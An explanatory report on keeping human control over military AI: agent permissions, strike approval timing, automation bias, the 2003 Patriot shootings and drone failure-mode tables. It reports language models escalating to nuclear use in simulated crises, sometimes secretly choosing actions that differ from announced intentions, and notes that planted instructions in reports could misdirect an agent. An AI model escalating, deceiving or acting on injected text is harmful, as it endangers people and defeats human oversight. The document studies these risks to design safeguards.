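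In May 2026, a larger experiment called MASH linked tools for all three functions into one process. Captain Adam Sochia said his team could complete five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier. This is one officer's impression, and the team had also had a week of practice. The Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

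Linking tools also combines their errors. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73% of the time. The last tool may also treat a doubtful target from the first as confirmed, as happens when caveats are lost when data moves between databases.

The latest DASH trial was a more realistic test. It compared runs with and without the companies' tools, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. But *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley's official account, gives no figures for speed or validity. Until the Air Force publishes them, the trials support using these tools to draft plans for a trained person to check, but provide little evidence for letting a tool carry out its own plans.

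### How advice becomes an order

A tool can gain control most simply when its plans are accepted by default. Suppose a plan takes effect unless the duty officer objects within 60 seconds. If the tool produces 12 plans an hour and the officer spends ten minutes on the telephone, about two plans will take effect without anyone reading them.

Advice can have much the same effect even when an officer has to approve it. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues warn that people may come to rely on an AI adviser and carry out its proposals "with minimal deliberation".

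Automatic sensor tasking carries risks even though a camera can't kill anyone. A drone that turns to follow a suspected launcher stops watching whatever it was watching before, which might be the road to the school. The planning tool can also skew the evidence in favour of its own suggestion. If it sends every camera to examine one truck, the staff will learn a lot about that truck and may miss a better explanation for what they are seeing.

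An agent, meaning software that carries out several steps towards a goal on its own, can cause trouble just by sending messages. For example, it might send an artillery unit a target's coordinates "for information". If the unit's software turns any message with coordinates into a fire mission, the agent has in effect issued an order. The people who specify these systems therefore have to check both what the agent may send and what the receiving system does with it.

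### What each limit costs in speed

The strictest choice is read-only access, which lets the tool see the data but not change anything or send messages. Someone then has to copy the chosen plan into the system that issues orders. This might take 40 seconds, and one wrong digit in a coordinate could move the aim point by a kilometre. It is usually better to let the tool fill in a draft order that it can't send. This arrangement would also meet Wei and Shu's condition that a model's output can't directly trigger an attack.

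If every act needs confirmation, an officer who gets 40 requests an hour and spends 15 seconds on each will lose ten minutes of that hour, and will probably start approving requests by habit. It is better to require confirmation only for acts that are hard to undo, reveal something to the enemy, use another unit's resources or apply force.

Software can check each plan before an officer sees it. A feasibility check can reject a plan that sends an aircraft 1,200 kilometres with only enough fuel for 1,000. With a table of which sensors work in which weather, it could also catch the kind of error that General Claude described. Checks against the rules of engagement can cover distances, times and permitted types of target, but an officer has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

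The checks take about a second, but mistakes in them cause longer delays. If the software wrongly rejects one plan in 20, and an officer needs three minutes to resolve each mistake, the average delay is nine seconds a plan. The software should also repeat the check when the officer approves the plan, because the rules may have changed since the tool wrote it.

Separate credentials give every tool its own digital identity and permissions. An agent that instead uses the duty officer's login can send anything the officer can, and the log will show the officer's name. The risk is greater if the agent reads outside material, because an enemy may be able to plant instructions in a report. Checking a credential takes a fraction of a second, but issuing a new one during an operation might take ten minutes, so the unit should set up credentials beforehand.

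The log should record the model, version and rules behind each plan, as well as the plans that the tool discarded before anyone saw them. If the tool keeps dropping "wait until the launcher leaves the village" because waiting scores badly, the officer won't know that waiting was an option. Recording rejected options takes almost no time unless the officer has to type a reason for each one.

### One request, from camera to strike

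Suppose the drone flags a possible launcher at 14:00 and an agent starts to organise a response. The nearest armed aircraft is six minutes away. The unit might set the agent's permissions like this:

| Time of request | What the agent asks for | Who permits it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Turn the unit's own drone camera towards the truck | Nobody; the request runs automatically | 5 seconds |
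| 14:00:05 | Send the armed aircraft towards the area | Duty officer | 15 seconds |
| 14:00:20 | Borrow a neighbouring unit's drone for a second view | That unit's officer | 60 seconds |
| 14:01:20 | Jam the launcher's radio | The commander who controls jamming | 120 seconds |
| 14:03:20 | Strike the launcher | The officer with authority to attack, who must issue the order personally | 90 seconds |

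The automatic request still needs limits. For example, the agent might be allowed to move the camera only within the unit's assigned area, for no more than five minutes, and never while the camera is watching over civilians or friendly troops.

The jamming request goes to a different commander because the person running the plan may have no authority over jamming. Ohlund gave DefenseScoop the similar example of an Air Force battle manager who can't order a space or cyber attack but can prepare the options for a commander who can.

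For the strike, the agent may prepare the order and attach the evidence. The aircraft's crew accept the order only with the credential of the officer who has the authority to attack, so a mistake by the agent can't release the weapon.

The four human decisions take 285 seconds in total but delay the strike by only 15 seconds. The aircraft leaves at 14:00:20, the officer issues the strike order at 14:04:50, and the aircraft arrives at 14:06:20. The officer could spend three minutes on that order instead of 90 seconds without delaying the strike further.

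If a missile battery could hit the launcher within a minute, the human decisions would account for most of the delay. The unit could then drop the second drone or the jamming, or request both at the same time. Some launchers that a fully automatic system would have hit might still escape. That is usually acceptable, because the software may have flagged a farm truck instead of a launcher.

### Language models in simulated crises

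A planning tool can also advise on whether to attack at all and how strongly to respond to an enemy. Researchers have studied this by having language models play national leaders in fictional crises.

Rivera and colleagues ran an early version with five models. In each game, eight copies of one model each led a fictional country for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, and ran every combination of model and starting scenario ten times.

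All five models escalated at the start, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. With no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of its actions and about 7% of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without safety training. GPT-4 itself and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons.

Those models are long out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 newer ones.

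In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games between two nuclear powers. On each turn, the model on each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

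The game's rules partly explain this. The side that escalates more on a turn gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. A model that holds back therefore tends to lose, even where restraint would have prevented a real war. To simulate accidents, the game also sometimes made an action one to three steps more escalatory than the model had chosen. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of such an accident.

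The effect of deadlines is more relevant to a headquarters staff, which often works to them. GPT-5.2 lost every game against other models when there was no deadline, but won 75% of its games when there was one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Even so, testing a planning tool only without time pressure could give a misleading picture of its advice.

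*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a format closer to an adviser's work. It asked eight models to recommend one of several options in 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and repeated each question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea.

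All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. The options appeared in a different order each time, so some of the disagreement may come from the order, which shouldn't affect a reliable adviser. A staff that asks once could easily get a recommendation that the same model wouldn't repeat. The staff could run the question five times in parallel, with the options in different orders, and show the commander all the answers, which would add only a few seconds.

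### What a staff can learn from the simulations

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) argues that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can make the models less aggressive. The paper repeats part of Rivera's experiment with a small model. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks.

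Those are large improvements from a few words and a changed setting. But Elbaum and Panter tested only one model, and even the improved versions escalated somewhat over the two weeks. The study also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals. An adviser that always recommends backing down would get an excellent score but be useless to a commander who has to defend a town. A lower temperature makes answers more consistent, which doesn't help if the model's advice is bad.

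None of these simulations put a human staff between the model and the action, so they can't show how often officers would follow aggressive advice. An experienced officer might reject a nuclear option at once, but subtler effects seem more likely, such as a list of five plans that leaves out a concession the officer would have considered. A specifier can guard against this by requiring every list to include waiting, withdrawing and negotiating, whatever their scores.

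A useful experiment would give several staffs the same crisis, provide half of them with a model's advice, and compare their final decisions. The DASH trials already compare teams with and without AI, but their published results cover speed and plan quality rather than escalation.

The rules on nuclear weapons have the same gap. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use, according to Jensen and colleagues, and the US Senate's draft bill would ban AI from launch decisions. But a president who makes the decision alone could still be choosing from a list of options that an AI model wrote.

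### Autonomy spread across a network

Agents are also hard to fit into rules written for individual weapons. According to Just Security, the US company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that would "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions". Just Security expects that individual weapons may become parts of a larger network that holds most of the autonomy. The Air Force seems to be moving in this direction; Colonel Teina Stallings-Lilly said at MASH that it was going beyond simple decision-support systems.

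Suppose recognition software finds a launcher, an agent chooses a missile battery and sends it the coordinates, and the battery fires as soon as they arrive. Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't cover the recogniser or the agent, and the missile only flies to the coordinates it receives. But together they select and attack a target without an operator, as an autonomous weapon does. A reviewer who examined each part separately could miss this. A network like this could become autonomous as soon as an administrator gave the agent permission to send messages to the battery.

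It is easier to put the limit at the weapons than to review every route from a sensor to a weapon. With 10 sensors, 4 planning tools and 8 weapons, there are already 320 routes, and the Air Force wants to be able to add new tools quickly. If all eight weapons fire only on an order carrying an authorised person's credential, no combination of sensors and tools can attack without that person. Weapons that have approval for autonomous use, or an exemption, would need a separate rule.

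The software that connects the tools could also enforce the limits. In its recent trials, the Air Force connected the tools through a government-owned program, so it could enforce every tool's permissions in one place, whoever supplied the tool. But a single wrong setting could give every tool too many permissions, so the weapons should still have their own checks.

One test would require a senior review whenever a change lets a message from software release a weapon without a new decision by a person. Giving the agent access to the missile battery would therefore require a review, even though nobody had altered the missile. This test is narrower than counting every network as a weapon system, which would give senior reviewers more cases than they could handle.

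## Giving the operator enough time and information to decide

A credential on a strike order proves only who approved the attack. That person may have had only three seconds to look at the target, or may have seen only the software's label for it. Whoever specifies the system has to give the operator enough time and enough information, and the time is easier to calculate.

### Thirty seconds for ten drones

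The air base described earlier could detect attack drones 6 kilometres away. Suppose the unit moves to a valley where hills hide each drone until it is 3 kilometres away. At 50 metres a second, the drone arrives in 60 seconds. The radar needs 10 seconds to establish a track and an interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach the drone, so the duty officer has 30 seconds to decide. If a sound decision takes 12 seconds, the officer has time to judge two drones that arrive together, but not ten.

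Even two decisions may be too many if 12 seconds is an average. Suppose four decisions in five take 9 seconds and the fifth takes 24. The average is still 12, but the officer will run out of time on more than a third of all pairs. The budget should therefore use a time long enough for most decisions, such as nine in ten.

The unit could put more officers on watch. Five could judge ten drones if the software assigned each officer a different pair within six seconds. But three shifts would need at least 15 qualified officers, and a raid of 12 drones would still be too many.

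Earlier detection gives every officer more time. Each extra decision takes 12 seconds and so requires 600 metres of additional warning, which means one officer could judge all ten drones if the radar detected them at 7.5 kilometres. Extending the range with a more powerful radar is expensive. Radar echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so detecting the same drone 2.5 times as far away takes about 39 times the power, and the hills would still block the radar's view. Putting a second radar on one of the hills would probably be cheaper.

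The officer could also approve the whole group at once, after checking that all ten tracks have the speed and course of attack drones and that none matches a friendly flight. This might take 25 seconds. The approval should cover only these ten numbered tracks, because otherwise the system could also target a light aircraft trying to escape the raid.

Finally, the unit could use supervised automatic fire, as in its raid mode. Instead of making ten decisions, the officer would have to notice one mistake among ten tracks in time to stop the interceptor.

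The second radar looks like the best first purchase, because the last two options save time by reducing the scrutiny each target gets. The operator can then keep automatic fire for raids too large to handle manually even with the extra warning.

### What the screen has to show

The Department of Defense sets three interface rules in Directive 3000.09, so that operators can make informed decisions about targets:

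- Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily. For example, it should clearly indicate which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform.
- It must give transparent feedback on the system's status.
- It must provide clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate the system's functions.

None of these rules includes a number, but a project team can test all three. For the first, the team could stop an exercise at random moments and ask the officer what the system will do next if nobody touches it. The right answer might be "fire at track 7 in six seconds". For the second, the team could change the system's mode and time how long the officer takes to notice. For the third, it could time how long officers take to switch off automatic fire in the dark while wearing gloves.

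An operator stops receiving feedback on a weapon's status when the link to it fails. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) illustrates this with a fictional operator who flies an armed drone towards enemy troop carriers. She can steer it by hand, but jamming may cut the signal. Or she can let the drone's AI complete the attack, but dust from the carriers might confuse it. The AI also can't tell friend from foe, because both sides use similar equipment.

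Her teammate reports that another operator has just lost contact while attacking by hand, and confirms that the target is well away from friendly forces. She chooses the autonomous mode and confirms the target. The video cuts out several hundred metres short of the carrier, and from then on she can't stop the drone or see what it does. She is able to learn that the attack worked only from her teammate, who has pictures from a second drone.

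The interface sensibly guarded against slips by asking her to confirm both the mode and the target, but it didn't help her judge whether the AI could cope with the dust. The European Defence Agency suggests showing operators the drone's estimated chance of tracking and hitting the target in the current conditions. It also wants training to cover what the drone does if it loses the target, since searching for the same carrier is very different from choosing another. She needs to know all this before she confirms, because she can't correct a mistake afterwards.

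### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that classifies flying objects and guides missiles to them. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's findings. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They checked it with identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends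 a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no answer and fired in self-defence.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. A second, unencrypted set of IFF codes might have identified the aircraft, but the battery didn't have them loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have.

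According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007) puts it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory. The two figures may be measured from different starting points, which is a good reason for a specification to define when decision time begins and ends.

Even a full minute would have given the crew little to check, because the symbol and the lack of an IFF response were both misleading. But the British inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had included little about false alarms. US Central Command found that they had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says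 Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

After this, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how units put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode, so the system couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On April 2, a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to its command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was under attack. According to Central Command's summary, as described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made everyone more confident. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

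Hawley gives a different account of the order. Radar interference had created a false missile track, and the officer in charge at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted the launchers prepared, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Because there was no real missile, the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

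The two accounts may be compatible, since an order to ready the launchers had the same effect as an order to fire. This also meant that the officer couldn't ready the launchers and then take a second look before firing. If Hawley is right, the officer didn't know what the system would do next. The directive's first interface rule now requires the screen to make that clear.

### What the Army changed

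Two of the 11 engagements that US Patriot units made in the war, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, so Patriot shot down about one flight in 20,000. The other nine engagements were against real ballistic missiles, and the panel judged eight of them successful and the ninth probably so.

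The panel concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

The most immediate change came after the second shooting, when the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The British recommendations included an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

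By 2006 the Army was also testing a battalion-level fire coordination centre to add oversight to engagement decisions, because it no longer considered two people in a van enough to run an engagement. Training began to include incidents like those of 2003, and taught operators to question the system's classifications.

These changes helped less than one might hope. Hawley reports that simulated friendly-fire incidents were still far too common in the 2006 test. Ten years later he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Training was not much longer, and operators moved to other jobs before becoming really proficient.

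Narrow training can also weaken other skills. For 12 years the Army had trained Patriot officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and an Army briefing found that some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). A unit that trains only for drone raids could have the same problem when a helicopter appears.

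### Trusting the software too much or too little

The Patriot crews showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. People may act on a wrong recommendation or fail to act because the system gave no warning. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the real risks of military AI come from such over-reliance rather than from the technology itself. The Patriot cases only partly support this, since the software's criteria were also faulty.

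The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, or undue distrust of correct output. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Telling operators to be more suspicious of a system's output could therefore also lead to deaths.

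*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both tendencies in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

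People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. This fits the theory that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer was often right, so these rates measure reliance more than error.

People who were better at the task were also less likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice question right did so 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Teaching operators to recognise aircraft may therefore protect them from relying too much on AI about as well as teaching them about AI does.

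In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%.

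The cadets also changed their answers more often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it described the adviser as still undergoing tests (4.6%). The comparable public group hardly distinguished between the two. This suggests that a label showing a system's test record can help, at least if operators know how to use it.

The study can't show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered, and they took the survey three years after the public did. They were also much better at the practice task, although the 8.3% and 18.2% estimates adjust for this. Nobody was tired or in danger, and none of the participants had to notice a threat that the system had missed. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate,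 appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

There is less evidence about undue distrust. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice at similar rates, in about 45% of trials. But judging by the number of trials they counted, they seem to have included participants whose first answer already agreed with the advice. A cadet who was right from the start and stayed right would then count as rejecting correct advice, so the result doesn't show whether training reduces undue distrust.

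An officer in a real unit who made errors at the cadets' rate of 8.3% would approve about one of every 12 targets the software wrongly nominated. The officer might do worse, because the cadets had to answer before they saw any advice, while most targeting software shows its label first. For a strike that allows several minutes, the software could hide its label until the officer has made an initial judgment, but 12 seconds per drone probably isn't enough time for that.

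### One operator and many systems

Forces often want one person to supervise several weapons, because automation reduces the work each weapon requires. But the operator then has more status information to monitor. Major General Michael Vane, who asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the Patriot shootings, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley warns that people are poor at watching for rare failures and slow to take back control when one occurs.

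Suppose an operator supervises eight armed drones. Each raises an alert every ten minutes on average, and each alert takes 30 seconds to deal with. The operator is busy only 40% of the time, but roughly two alerts in five will arrive while the operator is dealing with another.

If an enemy jams all eight drones at once, eight alerts arrive together. The operator reaches the last one after three and a half minutes, and a drone flying at 30 metres a second travels more than six kilometres in that time. The number of drones per operator should therefore depend on the worst event that could affect all of them at once. If every alert needs attention within a minute, each operator can supervise at most two drones.

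Mixing modes under one operator adds another danger. If four of the drones wait for confirmation and four attack automatically, an instruction that is safe for the first four may trigger an attack by the others, much as the order to ready the launchers apparently did at Karbala. It would be safer to keep all of an operator's drones in the same mode, or to give the automatic ones to someone else.

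### Turning judgment into numbers

A specifier can turn "appropriate levels of human judgment" into requirements that a reviewer can check. For the air base, they might look like this:

| Requirement | How to measure it | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time | From the moment the evidence is on screen to the last moment for approval | Long enough for nine decisions in ten |
| Information | Ask officers what evidence they have besides the AI's output | At least one independent source per target |
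| Option to refuse | Compare the effort of approving and refusing | One action for each, with any written reason left until after the raid |
| Workload | Share of time the officer is occupied in the busiest ten minutes | 70% |
| Training | Results on misleading cases that the officer hasn't seen before | 18 correct out of 20 |
| Planted errors | Share of deliberately wrong nominations that officers reject | 90%, while approving 95% of correct ones |

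The limits are only examples, and the right ones depend on what a mistake would cost.

An officer who expects a reprimand for every drone that gets through, but never for a mistaken attack, will tend to approve attacks even when refusing takes no more effort. Commanders should review both kinds of mistake in the same way.

Someone also has to be responsible for training. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a nominated person in each of its main budget-holding organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI are suitably qualified and experienced. Training for the base's officers should include practice on difficult cases. The US Army's inquiry into the Patriot shootings criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgment.

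The most direct way to test whether the officer's approval adds anything is to plant errors among the nominations. The unit should do this in a simulator or while the launchers are disconnected, so that a missed error can't cause a real attack. It also has to measure how often officers approve correct nominations, because an officer who rejects every nomination will catch every error.

The test needs enough cases to estimate the catch rate precisely. If officers catch 36 of 40 planted errors, the observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 77% to 96%. If they catch 180 of 200, the plausible range is 85% to 93%.

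The planted errors should also be rare. If one nomination in five is wrong during a test, officers will soon become more suspicious than they would be on a normal night. One planted error per watch, with three watches a day, would give the unit about 40 cases in two weeks. It would also keep officers in the habit of checking, which becomes more important as the software improves. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

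### Rushed approval against tight limits

If the duty officer has 30 seconds to decide whether to attack ten drones, each decision gets three seconds. Some would argue that it is safer to drop the approvals and let the software fire within tight limits. Suppose the software nominates 1,000 objects in a year, of which 50 are harmless. An officer with three seconds for each might reject ten of the harmless objects and approve attacks on the other 40. A rule that allows fire only in closed airspace, and only at objects with the speed and height of an attack drone, might exclude 45 of the harmless objects, leaving five to be attacked. It would probably also let some real drones through.

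Rushed approval can make a system look safer than it is and lead people to accept looser limits on the software because "a human checks everything". Hawley calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". However, he supports a high level of automation against very large missile attacks, where operators who insist on controlling each engagement could be overwhelmed.

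An online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) gives some support for dividing the work differently. People made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, and the best policy was to automate those cases and leave the uncertain ones to people. But nobody in the experiment was trying to make the AI confidently wrong, as an enemy would.

The Tornado case is a good counterexample to the argument for automation. Patriot's software already had limits on what it could classify as an anti-radiation missile, and the Tornado fell within all of them. Such limits prevent only the mistakes that someone foresaw, while an officer may know something they don't account for, such as a telephone call saying that an air ambulance is on its way. Supporters of automation can answer that the limits were badly drawn, and the British inquiry found that they should have been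 much tighter. But the people who set them presumably thought they were good enough, and the problem became clear only after a fatal accident.

Another objection is that earlier choices often cause the shortage of time. The base has 30 seconds because its only radar is in a valley. If the base can drop human approval whenever officers are too rushed to decide well, it has less reason to buy a second radar.

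Automation seems justified against a large raid in airspace closed to other aircraft, but not when many friendly aircraft are present. A unit whose situation falls between these can test the system twice with the same planted errors, once with an operator given three seconds to approve each engagement and once with the system acting automatically within its set limits. If more mistakes get through with operator approval, the unit should stop counting that approval as a safeguard and seek authorization for the system as an automatic one.

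If neither arrangement is good enough, the operator must hold fire until someone with a better view gives permission. The Air Force imposed that rule on Patriot in April 2003. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, but Iraq fired no more of them for Patriot to intercept, so the extent to which the rule weakened missile defense remained unknown.

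## Specifying what the system does when something fails

In April 2003, Patriot crews had to hold fire until someone with a better view gave permission. That rule works only if the crew can reach that person. A drone can't receive permission once its radio link has failed, so whoever specifies the drone has to decide beforehand what it will do then.

Whoever writes the specification lists the system's modes and the failures it can suffer, then draws up a table covering every combination of mode and failure. For each combination, the table gives the next mode, who is alerted, and who may restore the earlier mode. If a combination is missing, a programmer will have decided how the system responds, perhaps without noticing.

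The U.S. Department of Defense already uses the term "state transition matrix" for a table of the moves a system can make between operating states. Changing the matrix can trigger a new round of operational tests.

### Modes and failures of a patrol drone

Imagine a drone that patrols a road 40 kilometres from its base and carries two small guided missiles. An operator has to approve each attack. On an ordinary day the drone uses four modes:

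- *Patrol*: it flies a set route and searches for vehicles, with its weapons locked.
- *Track*: it follows one vehicle, with its weapons still locked.
- *Attack*: the operator has approved one vehicle, and the weapons unlock for that vehicle only.
- *Return*: it flies home by a set route, with its weapons locked.

Three more modes serve only as fallbacks, and the weapons are locked in all three. In *Watch*, the drone stays in its patrol area and keeps filming for up to ten minutes, then switches to Return. In *Manual*, the operator steers it by video. In *Land*, it comes down at the nearest of three guarded landing sites.

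Directive 3000.09 is a good starting point for the list of failures. Its definition of failure includes communications degradation, jamming, spoofing, decoys, coding errors, cyberattacks and human error. It also includes a *perceived* loss of function. This is sensible because the drone can react only to its sensor readings, so a false alarm will change its mode just as a real fault would. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 requires teams to analyse the effects of reasonable failure modes, and to define and demonstrate how the system responds to foreseeable inputs outside its intended design.

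Every failure needs a trigger that software can measure. "Poor visibility" won't do, but "visibility below two kilometres" will.

| Failure and trigger | From Patrol | From Track | From Attack, before the commit point | From Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost link: no valid signal for 5 seconds, or 1 second with a missile in flight | Watch | Watch | Abort, then Watch | Return |
| Lost navigation: satellite position and motion sensors differ by over 100 metres | Manual | Manual | Abort, then Manual | Manual |
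| Degraded sensor: camera fails its sharpness check | Return | Return | Abort, then Return | Return |
| Low confidence: identification score below the limit for 3 seconds | Patrol | Watch | Abort, then Watch | Return |
| Outside the operational design domain: visibility below 2 kilometres | Return | Return | Abort, then Return | Land |
| Suspected intrusion: software differs from the approved copy | Land | Land | Abort, then Land | Land |

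The alerts and the power to restore are the same whichever mode the drone was in:

| Failure | Who gets the alert | Who may restore the earlier mode |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Operator and air traffic control | Operator, after 60 seconds of unbroken signal |
| Lost navigation | Operator and air traffic control | Operator, once the position matches two landmarks |
| Degraded sensor | Operator and maintenance crew | Maintenance chief, after an inspection on the ground |
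| Low confidence | Operator | Operator, after identifying the vehicle from other evidence |
| Outside the operational design domain | Operator and duty officer | Duty officer, after ten minutes back inside the limits |
| Suspected intrusion | Duty officer and security team, by a separate channel | Base commander, after technicians reload and check the software |

Nobody can restore Attack. After an abort, the operator has to approve the vehicle again from the beginning. If the missile is still on the drone, an abort keeps it there. If the missile is in flight, the drone steers it into an empty field that the operator chose before launch.

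The ground station has to raise the alarm when the link is lost, because the drone can't. It should treat silence as a failure, not as a sign that there is nothing to report.

The ten minutes in Watch are based on the drone's fuel. At 25 metres a second, the flight home takes about 27 minutes, so a drone with 45 minutes of fuel can watch for ten minutes and arrive with about eight minutes of fuel left. With less fuel, it has to leave sooner.

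If the drone loses navigation, the attack stops, even if the camera still has a clear view of the vehicle. The drone needs its own position to work out whether the vehicle is inside the permitted area and how far the vehicle is from the school.

A suspected intrusion makes the drone land only if its own software has changed. The drone ignores and logs commands with invalid signatures, because if one were enough to make it land, an enemy could bring down every drone in range by transmitting junk. It also stays away from the base, because a hijacked drone carrying two missiles could endanger the base.

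### Two failures at once

A jammer often blocks the radio link and satellite navigation together. Covering every pair of the six failures would add 60 cells to the table, one for each of the 15 pairs in each of the four ordinary modes. It is easier to check a rule, which can put the fallbacks in the fixed order Watch, Manual, Return and Land. When two failures call for different fallbacks, the drone takes the one later in the order, and if it can't carry that out, it moves to the next.

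When jamming disrupts a patrolling drone's link and navigation, the table gives Watch mode for the link failure and Manual mode for the navigation failure. Manual comes later in the order but needs a link, so the drone switches to Return and navigates by matching its video to a stored map. Without landmarks to match, a position estimate that drifts by one metre a second would be off by 1.6 kilometres by the time the drone reached the base.

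A simple order won't always give the best answer, so the team should also work through the pairs of failures that a single cause could produce. JSP 936 also requires teams to consider failures that cascade from one system to another. For example, if a jammer sends eight drones home together and the runway can take one every three minutes, the eighth has to wait 21 minutes. If all eight had used their full ten minutes in Watch, each would have eight minutes of fuel left, and five would run out before they could land.

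### When each fallback is dangerous

Holding fire is usually the least harmful choice, because the force can try again later. It becomes dangerous when a weapon is already incoming, as it was for the ship with missiles 90 seconds away.

If the drone keeps watching, it preserves the track, and the crew may not have to find the vehicle again when the link recovers. But circling over one farmhouse also shows the enemy which farmhouse interests the crew. Loitering (waiting at a fixed point) gives a brief interruption time to pass, but it is a poor choice if the jammer is directly below, because the link can't recover there. Flying back to where the link last worked is often better.

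A drone that loses its link and returns by a set route can lead an enemy to its base. It may also approach friendly air defences without answering their identification signals, much as the Tornado did in 2003, so air traffic control is alerted when the link is lost.

Landing removes the danger of a crash into a crowd, but whoever reaches the drone first may take its two missiles and software. The European Defence Agency lists self-destruction among the options an operator might have to consider after losing contact. Self-destruction keeps the drone out of enemy hands, but the wreckage will fall on whatever is underneath.

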